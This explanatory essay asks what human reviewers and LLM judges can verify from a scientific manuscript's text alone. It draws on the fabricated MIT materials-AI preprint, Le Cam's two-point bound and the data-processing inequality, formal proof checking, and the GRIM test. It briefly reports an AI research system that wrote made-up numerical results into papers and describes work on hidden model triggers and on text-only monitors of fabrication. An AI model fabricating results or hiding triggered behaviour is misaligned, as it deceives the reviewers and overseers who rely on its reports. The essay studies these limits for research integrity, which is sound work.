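# What reviewers and AI judges can and cannot verify from the text of a scientific manuscript

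## What does a reviewer see, and what stays hidden?

In peer review, journals and conferences ask specialists to judge research before publication. The specialists receive a manuscript, which is the authors' written account of the work, including tables, figures, references and appendices. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (Dougherty and Kiesler, 2026) lists verification, gatekeeping and improvement as the three jobs of a review. Verification is the difficult one, because the reviewer was not in the laboratory or at the computing cluster where the work was done. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, now also write some reviews, using the same document or only part of it.

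### A preprint about AI in a materials laboratory

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint, a paper put online before any journal has accepted it. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists in its research laboratory an AI tool for designing new materials. The company had supposedly introduced the tool in three waves from May 2022 and assigned teams to the waves at random, which let him compare scientists who had it with those still waiting. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, and that patent filings rose by 39% and product prototypes by 17%. The best tenth of the scientists increased their output by 81% while the bottom third gained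 almost nothing, and 82% of the staff said they liked their work less.

Experts in the field found the paper convincing. A materials scientist recalled in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a May 2025 post on the blog The BS Detector, that Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called the work "fantastic" and his MIT colleague David Autor said he was "floored". An audience at the National Bureau of Economic Research received the paper warmly. The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Toner-Rodgers also submitted it to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and the blog post adds that his website listed an invitation to revise and resubmit. If that is right, one of the top economics journals had considered the manuscript and asked for a revised version.

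The doubts began with Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had only read the paper. *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Dugan and Lahart's reconstruction for the Wall Street Journal in November 2025, describes how the paper reached him. He thought the technology seemed too good for its supposed date. He could think of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success quiet. On 5 January 2025 he wrote to Autor and Acemoglu. At the end of that month Corning filed a complaint over the web domain corningresearch.com, which Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. In February the two professors took the matter to MIT's committee on discipline.

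On 16 May, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the veracity of the research. It asked arXiv, the server that hosts the preprint, to mark the paper as withdrawn. The review stayed confidential, so outsiders do not know which evidence settled it. Corning and 3M told the Journal that they had run no such experiment and had shared no data with Toner-Rodgers. He told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement permitting their use. A reader cannot tell from the preprint which account is true.

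Careful reading could raise suspicion but not confirm it. Months earlier, a writer at the Good Science Project had read every appendix and questioned whether a first-year student had time to classify 3,000 sets of laboratory notes by hand in several unfamiliar fields. The materials scientist who wrote the blog post thought wholesale fabrication was by far the most likely explanation, but conceded that a real laboratory might have supplied data. Better evidence came from two earlier drafts that Dugan and Lahart obtained. The scientists were in 421 teams in the April 2024 draft and 221 in the September draft, a change that nobody with only the final version could have seen.

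### Sound, plausible, new and important

The teams, the data and the roll-out (or its absence) are hidden facts, meaning things that happened, or failed to happen, in the research and that nobody can learn from the manuscript. Hidden facts also include raw data, the code as it ran and the runs that authors left out. A text-only judge is a human or automated reviewer who has the manuscript and prior knowledge, but has no code, data or logs and no way to gather new evidence about the work. Elkan was a text-only judge when he finished reading, with unusually good prior knowledge. A reporter who telephones Corning is not a text-only judge, because the call is a way to gather new evidence.

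Work is sound when the authors obtained the reported results as they describe and those results support the conclusions drawn. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, formally define soundness as a hierarchy. A finding is sound if the conclusions beneath it are sound and jointly support it, a conclusion is sound if the same holds of its results, and a result is sound if the method follows good practice and "plausibly produces the result". A reviewer can check the upper levels mostly by reading closely, since the results, conclusions and findings all appear in the paper. At the lowest level, however, a method can plausibly produce a number that it never produced, so a competent forgery could meet their definition. That definition suits their experiment on reasoning, but the one used here is stricter because it requires that the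 results were actually obtained as described.

How plausible a claim seems depends on what the reader already believes, so readers differ, and their impressions are not measurements of what happened in the laboratory. According to Dugan and Lahart, the preprint appealed to readers partly because it contradicted both Autor's hopes and Acemoglu's pessimism, and so seemed as messy as real life. The materials scientist found the same preprint far too neat, because it reported a clean, significant result for every question studied.

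Keita and Homan (2026) argue in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that review assesses whether results are plausible but leaves open whether they are authentic. They print two small tables of scores for a text-classification task and ask the reader to pick the real one, but both are made up. Without a genuine table, the exercise cannot measure how well people tell genuine results from fake ones, and Keita and Homan do not report trying it on any readers. It shows only that anyone can write a plausible table without running an experiment.

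Novelty and importance are also separate from soundness. A careful repetition of a known experiment can be sound without being new. The materials preprint would have been both new and important if it had been true, which is why it drew attention and people wanted to cite it. That interest is not evidence that anyone ran the trial.

### What reviewers usually get

Human reviewers mostly work from the manuscript. Keita and Homan say that reviewers face strict deadlines and have no budget to rerun experiments, so they accept the reported numbers without checking them. Some authors also share artifacts, which are the code, data, logs and other research materials outside the manuscript, but how often they do so depends on the field. Keita and Homan cite a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four leading security conferences, which found that 40% came with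 artifacts. In Econlib's *Economics Finally Trustworthy*, a participant in a large replication project writes that most social science papers still appear without their data or code, though sharing has grown since 2009. Even when artifacts are public, reviewers may not have opened them, since most venues that inspect artifacts do so after accepting the paper.

An LLM reviewer, where a venue permits one, may get less than this. Dycke and Gurevych test programs that write a review of a paper from its text alone. When they planted flaws in papers for these programs to find, they altered the prose, tables and captions but left the figures unchanged, because the programs would never receive them. Several of the materials scientist's objections to the Toner-Rodgers preprint came from looking at plots. One plot, of material novelty, had a shape suspiciously like that of a graph in a drug development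 paper that Toner-Rodgers cites, and a program given only the extracted text would have received just the plot's caption.

### Five things a manuscript can leave open

Hidden facts come in many forms, but most of those that matter for soundness answer one of five questions.

- Did anyone run the experiment? Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tried out a system from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up as papers. Several of the manuscripts contained made-up numerical results. On the page, a number with no experiment behind it looks like any other number.

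- Which runs or analyses did the authors leave out? Suppose a team trains a game-playing program many times, each time with a different random seed (a number that fixes the chance elements of training), and prints the top score. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a paper on Atari games, contains a warning about exactly this. The maximum is likely to be an outlier, and picking methods by their maximum rewards erratic ones over ones that do better on average.

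- Are the data what the authors say they are? A common failure is leakage, in which information from the test data slips into training, so that a supposedly unseen test set is nothing of the kind. Keita and Homan cite a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found such errors in 294 published papers across 17 fields.

- Does the code do what the authors describe? Beel and colleagues watched Sakana's system attempt an experiment meant to save energy. The version that ran improved accuracy and used more computing resources. A reader of the finished paper can learn that only if someone measured the consumption and printed it.

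- Did anyone check the claim against the literature? The same system relied on simple keyword searches and classed micro-batching, a well-established training technique, as a novel idea. A specialist would catch this one from memory. In a less familiar corner of the field, the phrase "to our knowledge, the first" gives no clue to how hard anybody looked.

None of the five cases requires deceit. The authors may not know about leakage or a bug in the code themselves, and then even complete candour in the writing does not help the reviewer.

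### One text, two worlds

In an invented example, a team proposes a new method for sorting items into categories. Its accuracy, the share of test items it labels correctly, is 94.1%. The baseline, the established method it competes with, reaches 93.0%, and that figure is correct. The team concludes that the new method is better.

In world A this is true. The team planned a single training run, carried it out and wrote down the score.

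In world B the new method is no better than the baseline. Its accuracy also averages 93.0%, but it varies from run to run with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.6 percentage points. The team trained it 20 times with different seeds and reported the best run. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the highest of 20 lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

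93.0 + 1.87 × 0.6 ≈ 94.1

One run of this method would reach 94.1% only about one time in thirty. With 20 runs, the chance that at least one reaches that score is close to a half, so World B requires little luck and about a weekend of cluster time.

The manuscript is identical in both worlds. It describes the method and reports the two scores, but doesn't mention any other runs. There were no others in world A, while in world B the authors left out 19. The work is sound in A but not in B, where the reported score was selected and so doesn't support the conclusion. A strict reviewer may object that a single score is thin evidence and ask for more runs, which is reasonable but requires information from outside the text.

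The spread of 0.6 points is invented, but real results also vary with the seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an image-classification set-up that averaged 94.42% accuracy but exceeded 95% with some seeds, which cuts the number of errors by more than a tenth. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) scanned 10,000 seeds and found a gap of nearly two points between the best and the worst, more than computer-vision researchers commonly count as a significant improvement. On a bell curve, that gap implies a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a point, so the best of 20 would gain roughly half a point, compared with 1.1 in world B. The invented spread is therefore on the high side for that set-up. Other set-ups vary more. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) describes neural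 networks whose accuracy ranged from 77% to 83% across seeds and three training procedures.

The missing spread doesn't reveal world B either, because honest teams often leave it out. The seed-scanning paper reports that publications almost never combine results over several runs, and suggests that many results are overstated because trial and error and peer review select for lucky seeds. Four years later, *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* still describes recent work that gives an average over seeds without the variance. A reviewer who treated silence about other runs as proof of world B would therefore condemn a good deal of sound work. Whether a more careful reading of the text could distinguish the two worlds is a question about probabilities, and it has an exact answer.

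## When can no reader of the text do better than chance?

Even though the two teams in the invented example could submit the same manuscript, a reader might still do better than chance. If world A led to that manuscript nearly every time and world B only once in a thousand, a reader who knew those odds should guess world A. Whether a reader can do better than chance depends on how often each world leads to each possible text, so we need a small model to make the argument.

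### The model

The hidden facts behind a manuscript can be those of world A, in which the work is sound, or world B, in which it is not. The same facts can produce different manuscripts, because random seeds vary and authors choose their words, so each possible text t has probability p(t) in world A and q(t) in world B. A judge accepts text t with probability a(t), which is 0 or 1 if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text. For an LLM that samples its answers, a(t) can be anywhere between 0 and 1, because its verdict can change from one run to the next.

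"Text" covers everything the judge receives about the work. If reviewers may put questions to the authors, it includes the replies, and the worlds count as indistinguishable only if every reply is equally likely in both. An honest team in world B, asked how many runs it made, would answer 20 and settle the matter. (Authors who choose their words to get past the reviewer are a harder case.)

The one substantive assumption is that the verdict depends on the hidden facts only through the text. This does not hold if, for example, a reviewer has heard gossip from the laboratory. The judge may have unlimited ability and time, and may even know p and q exactly.

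### When both worlds produce the same texts

Suppose p(t) = q(t) for every text, which is what "indistinguishable" means. The judge's overall chance of accepting is then the same number in both worlds:

a = Σ p(t)a(t) = Σ q(t)a(t)

In world A every rejection is a mistake, and rejections have probability 1 − a. In world B every acceptance is a mistake, with probability a. The two error rates add up to

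(1 − a) + a = 1

and that is the whole proof. A lenient judge with a = 0.9 wrongs only 10% of sound manuscripts but lets through 90% of unsound ones. A harsh judge with a = 0.1 has the opposite problem. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed items flagged and the share of flawless items passed, is 0.5 for both of them. A coin does equally well, as does a rubber stamp marked "accept".

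### When the texts differ a little

Two real laboratories are unlikely to produce exactly the same distribution of texts, so the useful version of the result allows some difference. The total variation distance, D, measures this difference. It is the sum of p(t) − q(t) over all texts t that are more likely in world A than in world B. D is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when no text can come from both worlds.

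For any judge at all, the two error rates sum to

Σ p(t)(1 − a(t)) + Σ q(t)a(t) = 1 − Σ a(t)(p(t) − q(t))

The judge wants the last sum to be as large as possible. The way to get there is to accept every text with p(t) above q(t) and reject every text with p(t) below it, which makes that sum equal to D. Hence

smallest possible sum of the two errors = 1 − D

This is the two-point bound of the statistician Lucien Le Cam. The textbook notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) approach it through the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which implies that any test risks at least one kind of error unless the two distributions have almost no overlap. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on catching a classifier's mistakes, writes the same minimum as the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities at each point. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) gives the bound as ½(1 − D), the chance of a wrong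 verdict when both worlds are equally likely beforehand.

With D = 0.2, the two error rates sum to at least 0.8 and balanced accuracy cannot exceed 0.6. A journal that accepts at most 10% of unsound manuscripts must then reject at least 70% of the sound ones.

Very different situations can have the same distance. If one in five manuscripts from world B contains an impossible statistic and the other four look exactly like manuscripts from world A, D is also 0.2. A judge who rejects only manuscripts with impossible statistics never rejects a sound paper, but still accepts 80% of the unsound ones.

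The bound also applies to the example with the 20 training runs. Suppose the single reported score in world A comes from a bell curve centred on 94.1 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the same as for single runs in world B. The best of 20 runs in world B also averages 94.1, but its standard deviation is only about 0.32. The distance between the two curves is about 0.31, so the errors sum to at least 0.69 and balanced accuracy is at most 0.66.

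The rule that achieves this accepts scores below about 93.7 or above about 94.5 and rejects those in between, where the best scores from 20 runs cluster. It rejects half of the sound manuscripts and still accepts 19% of the unsound ones. To use it, a reader must know both spreads and that the team made either one run or 20, which no real reviewer knows.

If the sound method's scores vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.32, the distance shrinks to about 0.06 and the ceiling on balanced accuracy falls to 0.53. The distance would be zero if the sound method's scores had the same slightly skewed distribution as a best-of-20 score.

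### What the reader should believe

Error rates describe a judge's record over many manuscripts. A reader with one manuscript in hand wants to know how likely it is to be sound, and for that there is Bayes' rule:

odds of A after reading = odds of A before reading × p(t)/q(t)

When the text is equally likely whether or not the work is sound, the likelihood ratio is 1, and reading the text doesn't change the odds that the work is sound. A reader who thought the work 80% likely to be sound should still think so after reading the whole manuscript, however well written it is.

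In the training example, the likelihood ratio depends on what else the reader knows. If the sound method would have a spread of 0.6, the printed 94.1 is about twice as likely in world B, so the reader's odds fall from 4 to 1 (80%) to about 2 to 1 (67%). If the spread would be 0.32, 94.1 is almost equally likely in both worlds, and the probability stays at about 80%.

When a text is uninformative, a decision-maker can still rely on the prior. In *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026), the least informative experiment returns the same observation whatever the truth, and the best response is the action with the lowest expected loss under the prior. If four in five submissions are sound, an editor who accepts everything unread is right 80% of the time, but their balanced accuracy is only 0.5 because they catch no unsound work. High raw accuracy on mostly sound papers is therefore weak evidence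 that a reviewer detected unsound work.

Background knowledge can justify starting odds that are far from even. Charles Elkan knew that few companies could have hosted the trial in the Toner-Rodgers preprint, so the trial was improbable from the start. An author who had run no trial could have written equally fluent prose, so the fluency did not make the trial more likely.

### Rereading, panels and averages

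Putting in more effort, such as letting the model reason for longer or averaging the scores of ten reviewers, does not lower the best achievable error, because the judgments are still based on the same text.

The general result is the data-processing inequality, which van Rooyen proves in two lines. Applied to peer review, the proof compares an editor who sees only the reviews with a reader who has the manuscript. The reader can imitate any rule the editor uses by first writing the reviews and then applying the rule. The reader's best strategy is therefore at least as good as the editor's.

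The same limit applies to a long chain of reasoning by an LLM and to an average of ten scores, because both are computed from the text. Reviewers may also make random choices, but randomness unconnected to the laboratory adds no information about what happened there. Rounding 94.13 to 94.1 in the manuscript can make the two worlds harder to tell apart, but never easier.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from a different task. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. An LLM judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three independent runs. When the same judge also received the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage quoted a price per square foot. A fourth run on the reply alone might have raised an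 objection, but the reply contained no grounds for one.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a lemma about stacked judges, where one judge reviews an AI model's answer, a second reviews the first judge's output, and so on. If each judge sees only what the previous one passed on, no later judge has more information than an earlier one. They exclude set-ups where the first judge only flags suspicious cases and a second inspects the original material. For the same reason, the lemma would not apply to a conference that used LLM reviews to decide which authors must hand over their logs.

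More reviewers can still catch more of the errors that are visible in the text, because one may notice an arithmetic slip that another missed. They help more when they read differently. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), AI reviews of the same paper are 8.7% to 9.8% more similar to one another than human reviews are, both in simulations and in real reviews from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. Reviewers who tend to make the same points also tend to miss the same things, so a fifth AI reviewer probably adds less than a fifth human.

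### The information gap and the capability gap

The sum of a judge's two error rates splits into two parts. The information gap is the error that remains even for the best possible reader, because the text lacks the needed evidence. In the two-world model it is 1 − D. The capability gap is the further error a given reviewer makes by missing what the text does show. Subtracting the best reader's errors from those of an actual judge gives it exactly:

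capability gap = Σ |p(t) − q(t)| × (chance that the judge picks the less likely world)

A reader's mistake adds a lot to this sum when the manuscript contains an impossible statistic, but nothing when the text is equally likely in both worlds, because then no reader could do better than chance.

With D = 0.2, a judge who rejects 30% of sound manuscripts and accepts 60% of unsound ones has error rates that sum to 0.9. No reader of the text can get that sum below 0.8, so a better judge could lower it by at most 0.1.

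Nobody knows p and q for real manuscripts, so only the total can be measured. If a stronger judge lowers the total from 0.9 to 0.85 on the same papers, then at least 0.05 of the weaker judge's error was a capability gap. Apart from sampling error, the information gap is no larger than the lowest total measured. It may be smaller, even if successive models have stopped improving, because they may all miss the same clue.

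### Why more evidence cannot hurt an ideal judge

The same reasoning explains why code and logs are worth asking for. Statisticians treat any source of evidence as an experiment, which assigns to each state of the world a distribution over possible observations. A manuscript alone and a manuscript with its logs are two such experiments, and deleting the logs turns the second into the first. By the data-processing inequality, the best judge who sees both manuscript and logs therefore does at least as well as the best judge who sees only the manuscript. This holds however a journal weighs accepting a fraudulent paper against missing a breakthrough.

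David Blackwell proved the converse in 1951. If one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the second can be obtained from the first by adding noise or discarding information. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. For example, raw data without the code may be better for spotting invented measurements, while code without the data may be better for finding a bug.

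Le Cam's "deficiency" puts an upper limit on how much the logs could add. Van Rooyen explains that it measures how far one experiment is from being a noisy version of another. If a reader could use the manuscript to imitate the logs convincingly in every world, the deficiency would be near zero and the real logs would add almost nothing. The logs help when they vary with hidden facts that the manuscript does not reflect. In the training example, a complete and genuine record of jobs lists one run in world A and 20 in world B. That raises the distance between the two worlds to 1, and the ideal judge makes no mistakes.

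Actual judges have no such guarantee. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four LLM judges to check whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some conditions they also saw a line from an official-looking record, from which the experimenters had deleted half the replacements. Of the 24 outdated citations affected by the deletions, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 from the documents alone and one with the record added. GPT-5.5 dropped from 23 to nine, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none.

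An ideal judge could have ignored the record, but it would also have known how often such records have gaps, and these judges had not been warned of this. When Shah and colleagues did warn them, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude regained most of the catches they had lost, though the change for Claude was not statistically significant, and false alarms also returned. Even correct material can make a judge less precise. Kumar and colleagues found that giving an LLM judge of summaries a news article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that identify a real defect. Adding an accurate reference summary removed 82% of that gain.

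Blackwell's result concerns a judge who knows how much each piece of evidence is worth and can use or ignore it. Van Rooyen extends the inequality to decision-makers under some constraints, such as fairness rules, but leaves computational limits to future work. Computational limits are the ones that matter for a tired reviewer or an LLM given too many documents.

### One pair of worlds and a typical manuscript

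A single pair of worlds that are indistinguishable from the text alone, one where the work is sound and one where it is not, shows that no text-only procedure can certify soundness in every case. Any judge who always rejects the unsound member of the pair must also always reject the sound one. To conclude that reviewers are guessing on the manuscripts they normally receive, one would also need to know how common such pairs are.

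Suppose one in ten unsound manuscripts reads exactly as it would if the work were sound, and the other nine contain errors an ideal reader would catch. The ideal reader then accepts 10% of unsound manuscripts and rejects no sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.95. This reader still cannot certify that a manuscript is sound, but reading it is clearly worthwhile.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose there are only four possible texts, numbered 1 to 4, and four equally common worlds, each of which produces one of two texts with equal probability.

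| World | Texts it can produce |
|---|---|
| Sound, first laboratory | 1 or 2 |
| Sound, second laboratory | 3 or 4 |
| Unsound, first laboratory | 1 or 3 |
| Unsound, second laboratory | 2 or 4 |

The distance between any sound world and any unsound one is 0.5, so a reader who knew which two worlds to choose between could reach a balanced accuracy of 0.75. But if the reader does not know which laboratory sent the paper, sound and unsound work produce each of the four texts equally often, and the reader can do no better than chance. The pairwise distances do not show this. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* gives the version of Le Cam's inequality that covers this case, with D defined as the distance between the average over all the sound worlds and the average over all the unsound ones.

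In real peer review, the relevant distance is between the distributions of sound and unsound submissions, and it varies with the field, the venue and authors' habits. A theorem about a hand-picked pair doesn't give this distance, but measuring a reviewer's errors on a representative set of papers can show that it is at least a certain size.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) applies Le Cam's two-point method to testing an AI model from outside, where a hidden trigger may almost never fire during the test but fire often in use. It presents its lower bounds as worst-case limits, against models built to satisfy its definition of unobservable. Mason and Anand are less careful about the scope of their claim. They say in their abstract that no monitoring system that sees only text can reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible fabrications, but in their own tests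 the length of an answer achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Combinations of text features reached at most 0.70. Both scores are too low to rely on but above chance, as one would expect if fabrications are hard to recognise in some cases and easy in others.

### How researchers have stated the limit

Keita and Homan conclude that nobody can tell real results from fabricated ones by looking at a table. They illustrate this with two invented tables, each listing the accuracy and F1 scores of four text classifiers. In one, the models improve from top to bottom, and accuracy and F1 never differ by more than 0.3 points. In the other, RoBERTa-base scores 6.5 points below its predecessor, BERT-base, and accuracy and F1 differ by up to 4.3 points.

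However, both tables are draws from q, the distribution of fabricated results, and estimating its distance from p, the distribution of genuine results, also requires draws from p. A fair test would mix many genuine and invented tables and count how often readers sort them correctly. Experienced readers might well do better than chance, particularly on tables like the ragged one.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "closed-world limit" for a judge that must decide only from the object and context it is given. Such a judge may go wrong because the decisive fact lies outside the text, such as the contents of a file or the outcome of running some code, or because the judge lacks a piece of public knowledge, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. For a manuscript, a literature search can supply public knowledge without the authors' help, but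 it cannot recover a training run that left no public trace. The survey presents the limit as a reason to build judges that gather their own evidence, and does not prove a bound.

Li and Chen (2026) make a point close to the one-text, two-worlds example in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*. Two research ideas can have identical wording although one rests on a completed experiment and the other on nothing, so by construction a judge who reads only the wording cannot tell them apart. Their experiment is a looser test because it compares ideas with different wording. In 26 pairs, an LLM judge chose between the next version of an idea that the authors had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tried. It preferred the authors' version 19 times to three on novelty but only 13 times to ten overall, and the remaining verdicts changed with the order of presentation. The judge was asked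 which idea was better, not which one had been carried out, so the near tie overall does not show whether the text contains enough information to tell them apart.

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) makes a similar, equally informal argument that seed selection, failed runs and hidden assumptions may be invisible in a manuscript. It proposes that reviewers of computational work start from the code.

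Le Cam's bound applies to any observation, including a manuscript, though no published theorem appears to state the limit for a single manuscript or for peer review. A theorem specific to peer review would have to justify an assumption about which hidden facts lead to which texts, and nobody seems to have done so.

Proofs from neighbouring fields give examples of such assumptions. Mason and Anand ask what a language model should reply to a question about a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. An honest model gives the study's conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it does not. A model that receives only the question behaves identically in both situations, so it cannot respond correctly more than half the time in both. This is the same as the exact case, except that here the writer lacks the information needed to tell the two situations apart.

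In Mason and Anand's second theorem, the model can look things up, and a supervisor with a limited budget oversees its training. The theorem assumes that checking a plausible fabrication would exceed the supervisor's budget in both worlds, so the supervisor sees the same thing in each and gives the same reward. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. Mason and Anand had a computer check their formal results, and they acknowledge that the real question is whether the definitions fit real systems. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022), an economics paper, gives a similar courtroom example in which a plaintiff with a false claim can reproduce exactly the distribution of evidence that a truthful plaintiff would present.

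The nearest theorem about published research concerns whole literatures. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, studies t-statistics, which express an estimated effect as a multiple of its standard error. He models an honest t-statistic as the true effect plus random noise from a standard bell curve. In his simplest example, true effects across a field also follow a standard bell curve, centred on zero, and every researcher tests the same effect twice and reports the larger result. Each reported number is then

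one bell-curve draw (the true effect) + the larger of two bell-curve draws (the noise)

In a field where true effects are distributed like the larger of two draws and everyone honestly reports a single test, the reported numbers have exactly the same distribution as in the selective field. Even with unlimited t-statistics, a reader could not tell the selective field, where effects average zero, from the honest one, where they average about 0.56 standard errors.

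The result extends to reporting only the best of k tests. The selection is undetectable if the tests are independent given the effect and the true effects contain a bell-curve component with variance of at least 1 − 1/k. For the best of 20 tests, that threshold is 0.95, slightly below the noise variance of a single test. Faridani assumes that the reader sees only the t-statistics (or the p-values computed from them) and does not know the true distribution of effects. A manuscript contains much more than a t-statistic, so his theorem does not show that the selection would also be undetectable to someone reading the full papers.

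Some kinds of selection are still detectable. When a researcher runs a second test only if the first misses the significance threshold, the distribution of t-statistics jumps at that threshold, whatever the true effects are. Faridani also built a test that, given enough data, detects every kind of selection visible in that distribution. In 19,155 t-statistics from 641 articles in leading economics journals, the test found distortions in all four research designs he examined, larger than sampling error or rounding could explain. It found none in 17,680 t-tests from large medical trials, which is consistent with honest reporting but also with undetectable selection.

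## What can the text reveal without any outside evidence?

Readers can find many errors from the text alone by using logic, arithmetic or general knowledge, or by comparing many papers. However, some kinds of selection can't be detected from the published numbers.

### Proofs

A mathematical proof is the clearest case, because the page contains all the evidence for the theorem. A false statement has no valid proof, so if the proof is valid, the theorem is true. This holds regardless of how the author found the proof or how many attempts failed first.

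In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about maps built from polynomials. According to the conjecture, if the Jacobian determinant of such a map (a measure of how it stretches volume near a point) is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. A reader can check the counterexample without trusting Alpöge or the language model that helped him, by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, so nothing can undo the map. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes the check as a symbolic calculation that takes seconds.

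Most proofs are much longer, and few referees are willing to go through them line by line. In formal proof checking, someone writes the statement and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks that every step is valid. In Alpöge's case, independent versions in Lean and a similar system, Isabelle, followed within hours. Porto also cites the mathematician Terence Tao's view that formalisation takes too much human labour to cover more than a small part of new research.

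The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the extreme value theorem, which says that a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded one) reaches a maximum. A faithful Lean version requires the set to contain at least one point. A second version omits that condition and is false, because an empty set has no point at which to reach a maximum. A third swaps the order of two phrases, so it says that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as large as at y, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. All three are well-formed Lean. The kernel would reject any proof of the false version but accept a one-line proof of the trivial one.

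Mismatches like these are common when AI systems do the translating. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave 227 textbook statements to an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and retry after error messages. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but two LLM judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Three human reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges, and a majority confirmed 54 as errors, or 24% of all the statements. The error messages produced most of the agent's gain in translations that compiled, but nearly half of that gain consisted of translations the judges rejected.

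Newer models do much better at translation. As the judge, GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, against 21% of those GPT-5.2 produced without tools. A closer review classed only four of the 54 rejections as translation errors. The true error rate on new mathematics may be higher, because Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, which included its own translations, and because textbook statements are easier than research claims.

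Some developers try to prevent mismatches between the formal and informal statements through their instructions to the AI. The prompt printed in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbids the AI to weaken a hypothesis or substitute an easier corollary, and tells it to leave a hard proof openly unfinished instead. A reader can also compare the two statements, since both are in the text, so missing a mismatch is a capability gap and not an information gap. As a further safeguard, the Lean and Isabelle checks of Alpöge's counterexample used a statement of the conjecture that had been registered in advance.

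All this applies only to complete proofs. "We checked the remaining 10,000 cases by computer" is again a report of work the reader cannot see. A theorem about an algorithm also does not show that its inventors ever ran it.

Papers without proofs also contain claims that a reader can check against other parts of the paper. *Do Methods Support the Claims?* (Ballakuraya, Mahyari and Srinivasan, 2026) used GPT-4o to extract the novelty claims from a paper's introduction and look for support in its methods section. Four scientists judged that, on 20 conference papers, GPT-4o's complaints matched those of the human reviewers better than unrelated reviews did. Agreement with reviewers does not prove that a complaint is right, and a methods section can describe a component that nobody built. But a reader can object without outside evidence when the methods section never describes something claimed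 in the introduction.

### Numbers that cannot occur

Suppose 28 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, in whole numbers, and the paper gives their average as 3.48. The answers must add up to a whole number, and no whole number works:

97 / 28 = 3.46

98 / 28 = 3.50

Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which checks whether a reported average of whole-number responses is possible given the sample size. With 28 people, an average reported to two decimal places can end in only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Someone who invents an average and picks the decimals at random therefore has a 72% chance of writing an impossible one. Five such averages would all pass about once in 580 attempts.

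The test depends on assumptions that a hurried critic can get wrong. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint, lists several, including that each answer is a whole number and that the sample size is the right one for that average. If each of the 28 people answered two questions and the paper averaged all 56 answers, 3.48 becomes possible, because 195/56 rounds to it. In a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal, a critic flagged some averages as impossible. The experimenters replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those averages possible.

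GRIM also detects little in large samples, because with 100 people or more, practically any average reported to two decimals is possible. The test is difficult to automate too. In a student thesis, Pleunes found that an AI script caught few of the errors, partly because papers often report the average, the sample size and the type of data in different places.

Psychologists have a similar check for p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and by convention a value below .05 counts as significant. Papers usually report it with a test statistic and the degrees of freedom, a number related to the sample size. The statistic and degrees of freedom together determine the p-value, so anyone can recompute it.

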